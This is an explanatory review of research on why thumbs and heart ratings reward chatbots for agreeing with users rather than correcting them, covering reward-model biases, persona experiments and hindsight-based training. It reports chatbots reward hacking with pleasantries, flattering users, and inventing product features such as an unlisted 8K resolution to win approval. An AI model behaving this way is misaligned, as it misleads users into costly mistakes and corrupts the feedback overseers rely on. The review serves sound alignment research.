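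The most visible change was a more cheerful tone. Answers used more exclamation marks but stayed about the same length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The more frequent use of "bye" is a case of reward hacking, in which a model earns a higher reward by exploiting a flaw in how the reward is defined. Users often leave a heart as a conversation closes, and in the training data messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The version trained with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

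The more important finding for corrections is that the reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, even though users often gave hearts to factual answers they believed were correct. A chatbot trained on its scores would therefore get little reward for being accurate. The reward model also sometimes gave valid refusals lower scores, because users tend not to react warmly to them. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the team used a separate safety reward to offset the problem. Corrections can disappoint users in much the same way, but Han and colleagues didn't test whether the reward model penalized corrections too. They concluded that hearts were probably useful only for improving tone and style, and that release decisions also need checks on factuality, helpfulness and safety.

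### Four biases in Meta's character chats

Nie and colleagues tried similar signals on Meta's social chat characters, which people use more for entertainment and company than for factual help. They trained models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, leave a heart, press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or write feedback. The predictions of thumbs-up and continued conversation largely agreed with the main reward model, which had learned from trained annotators' comparisons, so they looked promising at first. The team then found four biases that made the signals unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning.

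Users often delayed their feedback, leaving an early clarifying question unrated and then pressing thumbs-up on the concrete answer that followed. The reward model therefore learned to score long answers above clarifying questions, even though the question may have made the good answer possible. This could also discourage corrections, since a chatbot often has to ask something before it can make one, such as exactly when the user's passport expires.

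The team also found that thumbs-up clustered at the end of conversations, where flattery and pleasantries such as "have a good night" are common. The reward model could then credit the pleasantries for satisfaction that came from earlier help. This resembles the "bye" problem with hearts. Nie and colleagues link it to the sycophancy that OpenAI reported in ChatGPT after adding thumbs ratings to its training. Corrections, by contrast, usually come in the middle of a task, when the user still has something to fix.

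Differences between tasks introduced another bias. For example, the ratio of positive to negative ratings in romantic role-play was very different from the ratio in image generation. A reward model can therefore predict ratings fairly well by recognizing the type of conversation, without learning what makes one reply better than another.

The last bias came from the user's earlier mood. If a user had sounded delighted a few messages earlier, the reward model tended to score the latest reply highly whatever its quality. A correction might therefore get undeserved credit late in a pleasant conversation, or undeserved blame after a string of mistakes.

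The biases from task and mood mostly raise or lower the scores of all replies to the same message, so they have little effect on which reply the model learns to give. The other two are a bigger problem for corrections because they can favor one reply over another. Nie and colleagues present all four as observations and don't report how large they were.

### The failed twelfth version

The team had another reason for caution. In offline tests on user traffic, the reward model scored replies from V12, the twelfth version of the characters, above those from the previous version 70.7% of the time. Successful versions usually had win rates between 50% and 65%. On traffic from internal testers, V12's win rate was only 43.7%. In the live test, the share of people engaging barely changed (+0.05%), and engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. The previous version had raised those measures by 4.47%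 and 18.2%.

Nie and colleagues attribute the failure to overfitting, saying that training had pushed V12 toward replies that scored well with the reward model but didn't please people more. The failure can't be attributed to thumbs ratings, because the main reward came from annotators' preferences. But it does show that a model's score can rise while the product gets worse on the company's own measure of engagement. Afterward, the team treated win rates above 65% as a warning sign and aimed for about 60%.

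After V12, the team used the predictions of thumbs-up and continued conversation only to help rank candidate replies, alongside the main reward model. The highest-scoring reply to each message becomes a training example if its score is high enough. This applies less optimization pressure than reinforcement learning because the ranking can only select from replies that existing models have already written. But it doesn't remove the biases, since a biased score can still put a correction below a more flattering reply. The ranking also can't reward a correction if none of the candidates contains one.

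### Who presses the buttons

The few people who rate answers may not be typical users. The developers in *Reading Between the Lines* rated few turns, though they were fairly regular users with more than ten requests each. They gave far more feedback in their messages than through the rating buttons. About 7% of turns had a negative tone and 1% a positive one, perhaps because people need to speak up when an answer fails but can move on when it works.

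Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, work through what happens when satisfied and dissatisfied users rate at different rates. Let q be the share of answers that satisfy users, s the chance that a satisfied user leaves a rating, and d the same chance for a dissatisfied user. If each rating honestly reflects satisfaction, then:

share of thumbs-up = q·s / (q·s + (1 - q)·d)

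If satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to rate, Claude's 79.8% positive ratings mean that about 80% of answers satisfied users. If dissatisfied users are 2.5 times as likely to rate, which is the paper's default assumption, the true figure is 91%. If satisfied users are 2.5 times as likely to rate, it is 61%. A company can't tell from the ratings alone which is correct, because it sees only how many ratings arrive and how many are positive. Those two numbers aren't enough to work out three unknowns, which are the share of answers that satisfied users and the rate at which each group leaves ratings.

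Morandi and Viswanathan, who work at Cisco, cite a deployed system where 34% of ratings were positive but the corrected estimate of quality was 83%. That estimate comes from an earlier disclosure that Morandi co-wrote. In their new tests, which used simulated feedback, the raw share of positive ratings differed from true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points. Adding rough assumptions about how often each group rates reduced the error to 4 to 13 points.

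None of these studies measured whether a correction makes a user more likely to leave a thumbs rating. The ratings would exaggerate how much people dislike being corrected if annoyed users rate more often than contented ones, and understate it if annoyed users close the chat without rating.

Adjusting for who rates would not correct for errors that users don't notice. Morandi and Viswanathan define quality as whether a person would find the answer satisfactory, and the traveler would be satisfied with the wrong passport advice at least until June. *Reading Between the Lines* points out that a developer can be pleased with a subtly wrong answer or frustrated by a correct one they don't understand. If every user rated every answer, the sample would be representative, but in these cases the wrong answer would still get a better rating than the correct one.

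## Experiments in which users rate agreeing and correcting assistants

Randomized experiments can separate the effect of an answer from the habits of the person rating it, which thumbs ratings can't do. Researchers randomly assign people to an assistant that agrees with them or to one that doesn't, then ask everyone the same questions. In some of these experiments, however, the assistant that disagrees is also less warm, so agreement isn't the only difference between the two.

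### Four versions of one assistant

People often say they want honesty from AI. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, cite an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value. To see how people rate a truthful assistant when they use one, the Duke University researchers gave GPT-5.4-mini four personas through system prompts, which are instructions a model receives before the conversation starts.

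- The objective persona puts accuracy first, points out mistakes, and holds its position unless the user offers new evidence or a good reason.
- The default persona is the model without added instructions.
- The soft-sycophantic persona affirms the user's view before raising any concern, and raises it gently.
- The hard-sycophantic persona never tells users they are wrong and gives way when they push back.

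The researchers first ran the personas through standard tests. In one, a simulated user kept challenging the persona's answers and arguing for different ones.

| | Objective | Default | Soft-sycophantic | Hard-sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct after repeated challenges | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |
| Correct on neutral knowledge questions | 53.0% | 54.3% | 53.6% | 53.6% |
| Accepted the user's framing of a situation | 20.3% | 50.5% | 58.8% | 71.6% |
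| Cleared both parties to the same conflict | 19.4% | 24.6% | 40.7% | 62.7% |

The four personas did about equally well on neutral questions, so they differed in how easily they gave in, not in what they knew. The default persona was already quite sycophantic. On three sets of opinion questions, where 50% would be neutral, it matched the user's stated view 72% to 80% of the time.

In the first user study, 200 Americans each discussed three policy proposals with one persona. The proposals were stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day workweek and a ban on single-use plastics. After each discussion, participants rated their agreement with statements such as "Overall, I am satisfied with this conversation" on a scale from 1 to 5. Satisfaction averaged 3.76 for the objective persona and 4.41 for the default, and trust in the persona's information and reasoning averaged 3.73 and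 4.26, respectively.

After adjusting for the topic and participants' initial opinions, Naveed and Fain found that participants rated the objective persona 0.64 points lower than the default on satisfaction (95% confidence interval 0.39 to 0.90), 0.52 points lower on trust and 0.78 points lower on whether it had treated their viewpoint respectfully. Participants also rated the objective persona below both sycophantic personas on satisfaction and respect.

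In this study, people marked down an assistant that challenged them, but they rated the sycophantic personas no higher than the default. Naveed and Fain suggest that the default may already have been agreeable enough. The scale may also have hidden a difference, since an average of 4.41 out of 5 leaves little room for higher ratings.

The study provides limited evidence about corrections because the accuracy figures and the ratings come from different conversations, so nobody rated the objective persona for refusing to accept a false claim. The merits of a four-day workweek are a matter of opinion, so much of what participants marked down was probably argument rather than correction. Participants ended less confident in their opinion after 13.9% of discussions with the objective persona, compared with 3.6% for the default, although the overall difference among the four personas narrowly missed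 statistical significance (p = 0.056). They changed their opinions about equally often with all four personas.

The second study tested whether blunter feedback produces better work. Another 198 people each wrote two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbors. They revised each draft after at least two rounds of feedback from one persona, which was told not to rewrite the email for them. An AI grader scored the first and final drafts from 0 to 5 without being told which persona had helped.

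The emails improved by 0.34 points with the objective persona, 0.29 with the default, 0.32 with the soft-sycophantic persona and 0.24 with the hard-sycophantic persona. Final quality did not differ significantly between personas. Writers added about 15 words per email with the objective persona and 9 with the default, but the longer emails weren't measurably better. The task may have been too easy, since 64% of the writers described their English as advanced. Participants rated their satisfaction and trust only in the policy study, so it's unclear whether the writers also disliked the objective persona.

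### Telling people that they behaved badly

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 Americans. The experiments covered conflicts in which the user may be at fault, which are usually more personal than disagreements about plastic bags.

In the first two experiments, participants imagined that they had written a post on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The team chose four posts in which the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong but GPT-4o had excused them. Each participant read one post and a reply that either excused the writer or agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o that either approved or disapproved of what they had done.

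Participants then rated the response's quality, how likely they would be to use the AI again for similar questions, and how much they trusted its ability and integrity. They also rated how right they felt they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologizing. The table shows how much higher or lower these scores were when the reply took the participant's side. The trust scales ran from 0 to 7 and the others from 1 to 7.

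| | Written dilemmas, warm or neutral style (804 people) | Written dilemmas, labeled human or AI (801 people) | Live chat about a real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Trust in its ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Belief in having been right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
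| Willingness to repair the relationship | -1.34 | -1.04 | -0.49 |

All these differences were statistically significant. In the second experiment, the team told half the participants that a person had written the reply. This raised the quality rating by 0.64 points, less than the 0.90 points from taking the participant's side.

Participants rated the approving replies higher but were less inclined to make amends after reading them. In letters to the other person in the conflict, 75% of participants apologized or admitted fault after a critical reply, compared with 50% after an approving one. Participants described the approving AI as objective or fair about as often as the disapproving one, which suggests they didn't regard its approval as flattery.

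These experiments test disapproval more than correction, particularly in the live chat. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in a preprint with the same title, quote the disapproving chatbot's instruction to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The instruction applied whoever was at fault, so a participant who had behaved well would have had good reason to rate that chatbot poorly. The written dilemmas avoid this problem because forum users had reached their own verdict, but in those dilemmas participants were defending someone else's behavior.

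The experiments also had no neutral reply. When the team tried neutral replies, people often took them as approval. It is therefore unclear how much of the ratings gap between approval and condemnation comes from people liking approval rather than disliking condemnation.

### A choice among three assistants

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic version of GPT-4o with a challenging version, which questioned the user's views and offered counterarguments, and a neutral middle option, which offered several perspectives without taking sides. In one of the paper's studies, 500 people described a personal situation and had a short conversation with each version, labeled Model A, B or C in random order. They then chose the one they would most like to continue talking to.

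The sycophantic version won 54.6% of the choices, compared with the 33.3% expected from an even split. The other 45% of participants preferred an assistant that did not simply take their side. The published test statistic implies that the two other assistants received 125 and 102 choices, but it doesn't show which received which. If these choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the sycophantic version would beat its two rivals in 69% and 73% of pairwise comparisons. That is a stronger preference than in HH-RLHF or Chatbot Arena, where the more agreeable response won 59% of the time with ties excluded. The difference is unsurprising because the team built these assistants to differ in agreement and asked people about their own lives.

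Those who chose the sycophantic version were more likely than others to say that it had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Similarly, in a separate study of 391 people, participants rated the sycophantic version above the neutral one by 0.54 standard deviations for emotional support and 0.73 for esteem (recognition of their strengths). For information, the difference was 0.07, which could easily be chance. A single vote or thumbs-up would not separate emotional support and esteem from information.

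The longest study followed 1,364 people for three weeks. One group had no AI conversations, and the others had up to 12 with one of the three versions of the chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues chose topics where uncritical approval could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. After each session, people with the sycophantic version rated the conversation more helpful, felt better, felt more understood and were more inclined to act on the advice. The sense of being understood grew over the three weeks, although the chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations.

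The same group reported slightly less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions, averaging 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. The team had registered this measure as exploratory. Participants also became nearly as inclined to ask the AI for personal advice as to ask friends and family, though they did not spend less time with other people. Even if users noticed the lower satisfaction, their ratings of the chat wouldn't reflect it, because it concerns their other relationships.

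### When correction improves the result

Unlike most personal dilemmas, the task in *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) had answers that could prove the assistant wrong. The researchers asked 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning to fix two programs, one that predicted who had a high income and one that predicted the quality of wine. Each program contained four planted errors, such as a badly unbalanced dataset.

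Every student used a sycophantic chatbot for one program and a correcting chatbot for the other, with 10 to 15 minutes for each. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1. Before either replied, another copy of the model, which had the solutions, identified what the student had misunderstood and passed this to the chatbot. The sycophantic chatbot had instructions to go along with the mistake. The correcting chatbot had no extra instructions and usually corrected the student.

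The team scored each repaired program on a scale from its original performance (0%) to that of a fully corrected version (100%). Students achieved 49% of the possible improvement on average with the correcting chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one, which was statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. They brought mistaken ideas to both chatbots about equally often and relied on both to a similar extent, but they spent more of their time following bad advice with the sycophantic chatbot.

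This large difference in results barely affected the students' opinions of the chatbots. On seven-point scales, they rated how helpful the chatbot was, whether they could rely on it and whether they had enjoyed using it, and none of the three ratings differed significantly. Students did have some sense of the better result. They gave the correcting chatbot higher marks for suggesting alternative ideas and were more confident after using it that the program had improved.

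The interviews suggest why. Seventeen of the 24 students did not notice the sycophancy, and some blamed their own questions for the poorer session. One student told the correcting chatbot that the income program wasn't overfitting. A program overfits when it fits the training data so closely that it does badly on new cases. Overfitting was one of the planted errors, and the chatbot explained that it was present, but the student still didn't believe it and rated the chatbot as unreliable because it disagreed. This is a single case, though a clear one, of a user marking down a correct answer for contradicting them.

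Overall, the students neither rewarded nor punished corrections, so the study is weaker evidence of a preference for agreement than the experiments on conflicts. Bo and colleagues also planned their small sample to detect differences of about 0.6 standard deviations, so they could have missed a moderate preference in either direction.

### When agreement lowers trust

Two other experiments found that sycophancy can backfire. The earlier one, *Flattering to Deceive* (Carro, 2024), asked 100 people three factual questions, such as the month Napoleon died. Participants made a guess, consulted a chatbot and then gave a final answer. Half of them had the standard ChatGPT of the time, and half had a version instructed to agree with them. They had to use the chatbot for the first question but could ignore it for the other two.

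With standard ChatGPT, 47 of 50 people used the chatbot and followed it on all three questions, compared with 29 of 50 with the sycophantic version. This behavior is arguably better evidence of trust than answers to a questionnaire.

Carro also showed half of each group the correct answer after each question. On the questionnaire, trust in the sycophantic version fell significantly among people who had seen the answers (p = 0.0016) but did not change significantly among those who hadn't (p = 0.26). The ratings from people who had seen the answers are closer to hindsight ratings than immediate ones.

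However, of the 16 people who followed the sycophantic chatbot throughout without ever seeing the correct answers, 15 described its responses as unreliable or inaccurate, and 12 of those gave its habit of agreeing as the reason. Someone who guesses a month and hears three times in a row that the guess is right may reasonably wonder whether the chatbot is checking anything, while a traveler who is sure about a passport rule would find the same agreement unremarkable.

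Carro acknowledges that the sycophancy was highly exaggerated, and many participants recognized the chatbot's behavior as abnormal. Carro also excluded people whose sycophantic chatbot slipped into giving accurate answers, and rejected 70 submissions in all for this or for not following instructions. Removing people after assigning them to groups weakens the comparison because it can make the groups less alike. The experiment shows that people distrust blatant agreement on factual questions, which is evidence against the idea that users always like agreement.

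Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, found a more conditional effect. They had 224 people discuss driverless cars with GPT-4o. All four versions of the chatbot began with a balanced overview. Two then adopted the participant's opinion, and two kept presenting both sides. In each pair, one version gave compliments such as "That's an excellent point!", and the other was neutral and professional.

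The main measure was authenticity, which participants rated from 1 to 7. They gave lower scores if, for example, they thought the chatbot was pretending to please them. When the chatbot was complimentary, adopting the participant's opinion reduced its authenticity score from 4.03 to 3.55. When it was neutral, adopting the opinion raised the score from 3.71 to 4.09. One participant compared the complimentary, agreeing version to a "yes man" whom people stop taking seriously.

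The evidence about trust is less direct. Sun and Wang used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate factor, and found that the changes in authenticity carried over to trust. But agreement also had an opposite effect on trust. Participants reported less annoyance and resistance when the chatbot adopted their opinion (2.09 versus 2.75), and this was associated with more trust.

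Participants here had no correct answer to check, since the future of driverless cars is a matter of judgment. But they could see the chatbot change its position, because it first presented both sides of the question and then dropped one as soon as they gave their opinion. Carro's participants also had a clue, either the correct answer or how regularly the chatbot agreed. Most of the students fixing programs missed the sycophancy, and they rated the two chatbots alike. This pattern suggests that users penalize sycophancy when they can recognize it, which helps little with the mistakes they are least able to spot.

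### Disagreement or a cold manner

Users may give a correcting assistant low ratings because they dislike its manner, rather than because they dislike being corrected. Naveed and Fain instructed their objective persona to be direct and respectful, but also to be brief and skip unnecessary praise, while they instructed the sycophantic personas to be warm. The objective persona did worst on respect, the rating that a brusque manner would lower most. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they can't tell whether agreement, manner or both caused the difference. The comparison with the default persona is somewhat fairer because it had no instruction to be warm, but its ordinary manner may still have been friendlier.

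Separating the effects of agreement and manner on user ratings requires an experiment that varies them independently, with warm and cool versions of both agreement and disagreement. If manner fully explains the difference in ratings, users should rate agreeing assistants no higher than disagreeing ones with the same manner.

In the first experiment on Reddit dilemmas, Cheng and colleagues used approving replies written by GPT-4o. They had GPT-4o rewrite each one to reach the opposite verdict, using the arguments of the forum's top comment but keeping the original style. GPT-4o then rewrote all the replies in the tone of a close friend. Participants still rated the approving replies higher. The friendlier tone did not significantly change quality ratings or the advantage of approving replies in those ratings.

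This is the best evidence that disagreement itself lowers an assistant's rating. It isn't conclusive, because each combination had only about 200 readers and the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of tone. The one exception was that approval raised trust in the AI's integrity much less when the reply was warm, which is consistent with Sun and Wang's finding that people doubt agreement when it comes with compliments.

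Sun and Wang also vary stance and manner separately, and their results suggest that manner can reverse the effect of agreement. But participants barely noticed the difference in manner, rating the complimentary versions 4.97 out of 7 for warmth, politeness and similar qualities and the neutral versions 4.81. The versions that didn't agree also only listed pros and cons, so no participant was told they were wrong.

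Ibrahim and colleagues gave all three of their assistants identical instructions on tone, which partly controls for manner. But to keep the neutral assistant neutral, they also passed its answers through a second step that removed validating and affirming language. Such language makes an answer sound warm as well as expressing agreement, so participants who preferred the sycophantic assistant could have been responding to the warmth or the agreement.

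The correcting chatbot in Bo and colleagues' study kept GPT-4.1's usual friendliness. In their illustration, it opens with "Great idea, but let's correct some misconceptions". They found no clear penalty for correction, which could mean that people will accept a correction if it is pleasant enough. It could equally mean that the sample was too small to detect a penalty. They did not test a colder version for comparison, so we can't tell from this study which explanation is right.

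One of the students said of overly agreeable chatbots, "I'd rather have the chatbot be rude". No experiment here tested that preference on a plain factual mistake. A test would need people who sincerely hold a false belief, such as the traveler with the expiring passport, and an assistant that either agrees with them or corrects them, in a warm or a cool tone. If the warm correction scored as well as the warm agreement, the penalty would be mostly due to wording. A lower score would mean that a warmer tone alone does not remove the penalty.

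## Why an immediate rating misses the later value of a correction

Users rate a correction before finding out whether it was right, and friendlier wording wouldn't change that even if it made the correction more pleasant to read. The traveler bound for Bali reads the passport warning in April but doesn't learn how useful it was until June. Four separate causes keep that later knowledge out of the rating, and asking for the rating later would fix only some of them.

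### Four causes

The warning immediately gives the traveler a form to fill out, a fee to pay and some worry, but the benefit, boarding a plane, comes two months later. A rating given in the first minute reflects all of the annoyance and, at best, a guess about the benefit. This can lower the rating even if the traveler fully believes the warning.

A person who holds a false belief judges the correction by that belief. A traveler who is certain that a passport is good until its expiry date will see the warning as the chatbot's mistake. One student in Bo and colleagues' programming experiment similarly called the correcting chatbot unreliable because it disagreed. Showing the traveler Indonesia's entry rules straight away could change the rating within a minute. Likewise, trust in Carro's agreeing chatbot fell significantly only among people who saw the right answers.

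When a correction prevents a harm, the user never sees that harm. The traveler who renews the passport has an uneventful flight, remembers only the fee, and may even decide that the warning was fussy. The traveler who trusted the agreeing answer gets clear proof of the error at the check-in desk. Delaying the rating therefore exposes a bad agreeing answer more reliably than it rewards a good correction.

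Finally, users who discover the error rarely return to rate the answer. By June the chat is far down the traveler's history, and rebooking the flight is more urgent. *Reading Between the Lines* found that about a third of conversations in a developers' chat tool consisted of a single user message, so the company had no later message showing how the advice turned out. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude users who expressed regret did give low ratings, but those users had gone back to the same conversation to express it.

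### An invented example in which the ranking reverses

Suppose that 100 misinformed users get an answer that agrees with them and another 100 get one that corrects them. Each user rates the answer immediately and again after experiencing the consequences. The numbers here are invented.

| | Agreeing answer | Correcting answer |
|---|---|---|
| Users who approve at once | 80 | 60 |
| Users who approve after the consequences | 30 | 90 |

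The agreeing answer leads by 20 points at first and trails by 60 points later. A company that collects only the first set of ratings would train its chatbot to agree.

Now suppose that nobody asks again, and only 2% of users come back on their own to replace their first rating. If they are typical of their group, approval of the agreeing answer falls from 80% to 79%, and approval of the correcting answer rises from 60% to 60.6%. The lead shrinks from 20 points to 18.4. If a share p of users came back, the two answers would tie when

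80 - 50p = 60 + 30p

which gives p = 0.25. A quarter of all users would have to return before the company's average stopped favoring the wrong answer. Disappointed users may be more likely to return than satisfied ones, but that can't rescue the average. Even if both returning users in the first group switched from approval to disapproval, and both in the second group switched the other way, the agreeing answer would still lead by 78 to 62.

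The late ratings are much more informative if the company keeps them separate from the early ones. If 10,000 users see each answer and 2% come back to rate it later, each answer gets 200 late ratings. About 60 of the 200 would approve of the agreeing answer, compared with 180 of the 200 for the correcting one. The reversal would be obvious if the people who came back were reasonably typical, but combining the late ratings with the early ones hides it.

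The figure of 90 is probably too high, because it assumes that users notice the harm they avoided. If none did, approval of the correcting answer might stay at 60%. That would still be higher than approval of the agreeing answer, which drops to 30% once its users run into trouble.

### Asking the same people twice

Real data of this kind are scarce. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected some for *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, using a browser extension that detects when someone asks a chatbot about a subject such as travel, shopping or a job application. When the conversation ends, the extension prompts the person to rate six qualities, including accuracy and trustworthiness. If it later detects a related event, such as a booking confirmation in the person's email, it asks whether they would now rate the conversation differently.

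Eight people used the extension for two weeks and rated 71 of 182 conversations a second time. Ratings of trust and relevance changed the most, and most changes in trust were downward. Participants said they changed their minds after checking other sources or reconsidering their options, rather than simply because time had passed.

This is weak evidence, because the change in trust was only just significant (p = 0.045) with eight people and six qualities, and the team presents its findings as exploratory. The study also didn't compare corrections with answers that agreed with the user. The second rating can still come too early. A traveler who booked flights on a chatbot's advice would get the follow-up question when the confirmation arrived, weeks before anyone at the airport checked the passport.

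### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, give the problem a mathematical form. They split time into the conversation, which ends at step k, and the N steps that follow, during which the user acts on the answer. What matters to the user is the utility of those later steps:

U = sum of γ^t · r(s_t, a_t; θ), for t from k to k + N

Here s_t is the state of the world at step t, a_t is what the user does, θ stands for the user's preferences, and r is how good that step is for someone with those preferences. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. For the traveler, the state includes the passport's expiry date and Indonesia's entry rule, and the possible actions include renewing the passport and flying with the old one.

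A user who gives a rating at step k has to predict all this. The foresight value is the utility the user should expect if the world is as they believe it to be when the conversation ends:

foresight value = expected U, with the state of the world drawn from b(s | z)

The z is the user's state of mind, which reflects everything they have just read, and b is the belief that results. The hindsight value is the same expectation, except that the state of the world comes from a source the answer can't influence:

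hindsight value = expected U, with the state of the world drawn from P(s)

In practice, P comes from a world model, a model that predicts how things will turn out. The researchers keep the chatbot's answer out of the world model's prompt so the answer can't sway the prediction.

The foresight and hindsight values of an answer can be far apart. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the trip is worth 1 to the traveler, being turned away at the desk is worth -1, and the money and trouble of renewing the passport subtract 0.2. The agreeing answer leaves the traveler 95% sure that the passport is fine, so flying with it has a foresight value of 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (-1) = 0.90. The correcting answer persuades the traveler to renew, which has a foresight value of 1 - 0.2 = 0.80. The traveler therefore rates the agreeing answer higher. But the entry rule does apply, so the hindsight values are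 -1 for the agreeing answer and 0.80 for the correcting answer.

Training on foresight rewards a chatbot for raising false hopes. The chatbot's answer changes what the user believes. The user relies on that belief to choose a plan and predict its outcome, then rates the answer according to the prediction. The reward model learns to give high scores to whatever made the prediction more optimistic, and training makes the chatbot produce more of it. For example, an answer that raises the traveler's certainty from 95% to 99% raises the foresight value from 0.90 to 0.98, but it doesn't change Indonesia's entry rule, so the traveler still doesn't get on the plane. The user doesn't have to be careless or vain for this to happen, because the rating is reasonable given what they believe.

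Hindsight removes that reward because the traveler's confidence no longer affects the estimate of how the trip goes. The answer can change the score only by changing what the traveler does. If an answer makes the traveler overconfident, the traveler uses the old passport and the score is -1.

Liang and colleagues point out that this holds even if the world model is inaccurate. The model's errors don't depend on the chatbot's answer, so the chatbot gains nothing by distorting the facts. This removes the incentive to mislead, but the world model can still share the user's mistakes. If it also treated the expiry date as the only thing that mattered, it would predict a pleasant trip, and the chatbot would be rewarded for agreeing with the user.

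Hindsight also has to look far enough ahead. The researchers prove that when hindsight covers N steps, the error in the measured difference between two chatbots is at most

γ^(N+1) · (r_max - r_min) / (1 - γ)

where r_max and r_min are the best and worst possible rewards for a single step. An immediate rating corresponds to N = 0. With γ = 0.9, looking 20 steps ahead cuts this limit by 88%. The guarantee is smoother than life often is, though. A rating in May would tell the company no more about the passport than one in April, because everything depends on one morning in June.

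### Training on simulated hindsight

The team tested the idea by training small chatbots as advisers in three simulated settings: an online shop, restaurant recommendations and online courses. In each conversation, a customer had three options and one firm requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. Only the chatbot could see a table with the price and eight features of every option, so the customer had to ask. The table left some features unspecified, so sometimes the honest answer was that the information wasn't listed.

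During this training, Llama 3.1 70B, a larger model from Meta, played the customer and gave the ratings instead of people. It talked to the chatbots of two shops, decided what to buy, if anything, and rated which shop's service was more satisfactory. With immediate feedback, it based its rating only on the conversations. With partial hindsight, it was first shown how its purchase had turned out. The researchers collected 10,000 such comparisons for training in each setting.

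They then measured what customers actually got:

- A customer who buys nothing has a utility of 0.
- A customer who buys something that fails the requirement has a utility of -1.
- Otherwise, the utility is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid.

If two televisions have 8K resolution and cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the dearer one scores 0.77.

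The table shows the shop results for Llama 2 7B, with satisfaction rescaled to run from -1 to 1. The researchers trained the chatbot in two ways, by reinforcement learning with a reward model and by direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits the chatbot to the comparisons without a separate reward model.

| | Satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, immediate feedback | 0.97 | -0.71 |
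| Reinforcement learning, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | -0.51 |
| DPO, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

As training on immediate feedback continued, satisfaction rose and utility fell. By the end, satisfaction was equivalent to about 4.9 on a five-point scale, but average utility was -0.71. Only buying a product that lacked the feature the customer needed scored below zero, so at least 71% of the simulated customers had done that.

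Partial hindsight raised utility above zero, and satisfaction was equivalent to about 3.8 out of 5. It helped even when the chatbot's own small model simulated the outcomes, and utility was 0.12 after reinforcement learning. In tests with Llama 3 8B on restaurants and courses, immediate feedback again raised satisfaction but reduced utility, while hindsight improved utility.

The conversations show that the satisfaction came from false claims. In one, the listing for a $1,010 television didn't give its resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback said that the set had 8K and was the cheapest that did, so the customer chose it. The chatbot trained on hindsight recommended the $1,438 set, which really was the cheapest with 8K. In another conversation, no set had 8K. The first chatbot claimed that two did, and the second told the customer that none did.

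Training on hindsight didn't make the chatbots completely honest. One customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and both a $950 model and a $770 model had them. The chatbot trained on partial hindsight said that only the $950 model was suitable. Because partial hindsight covers only the purchase the customer made, a customer who buys the $950 model will find that the racks adjust and be satisfied, without learning that they could have saved $180.

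Liang and colleagues also ran general tests on chatbots trained only on shopping. One test measured how far a model's answers shifted when the user's stated preferences changed, a form of sycophancy. The scores differed only slightly, at 68.5% for the original Llama 3 8B, 70.0% after immediate feedback and 66.7% after hindsight feedback. The effect on made-up information was clearer. Average accuracy on four tests was 44% for the original model, 43% after immediate feedback and 50% after hindsight feedback.

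### What human shoppers thought afterward

The researchers then recruited 200 people online and gave each a shopping task with an assigned requirement. Half consulted a version of Llama 3 8B trained on immediate feedback, and the other half consulted one trained on partial hindsight. After deciding what to buy, participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their item met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item.

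| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | -0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at the immediate ratings would have called this a tie, since a difference of 0.05 points could easily be chance with about 100 people in each group. In the invented example, the ratings favored the worse chatbot. Here they didn't, but they also didn't show that one chatbot had left most of its buyers wanting to return what they bought. Immediate ratings tracked utility among people who used the chatbot trained on hindsight, but had no significant link to utility among those who used the other one. The ratings stopped being informative when the chatbot was misleading, which is when a company would most need them.

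The study took about five minutes, so the drop from 3.74 to 2.65 comes from new information rather than the passage of time. The result applies mainly to users who judge an answer by a false belief. The study provides little evidence about how people weigh a drawback today against a benefit in two months. It also doesn't test whether people value avoiding a harm, because participants who bought nothing received no further information before their second rating.

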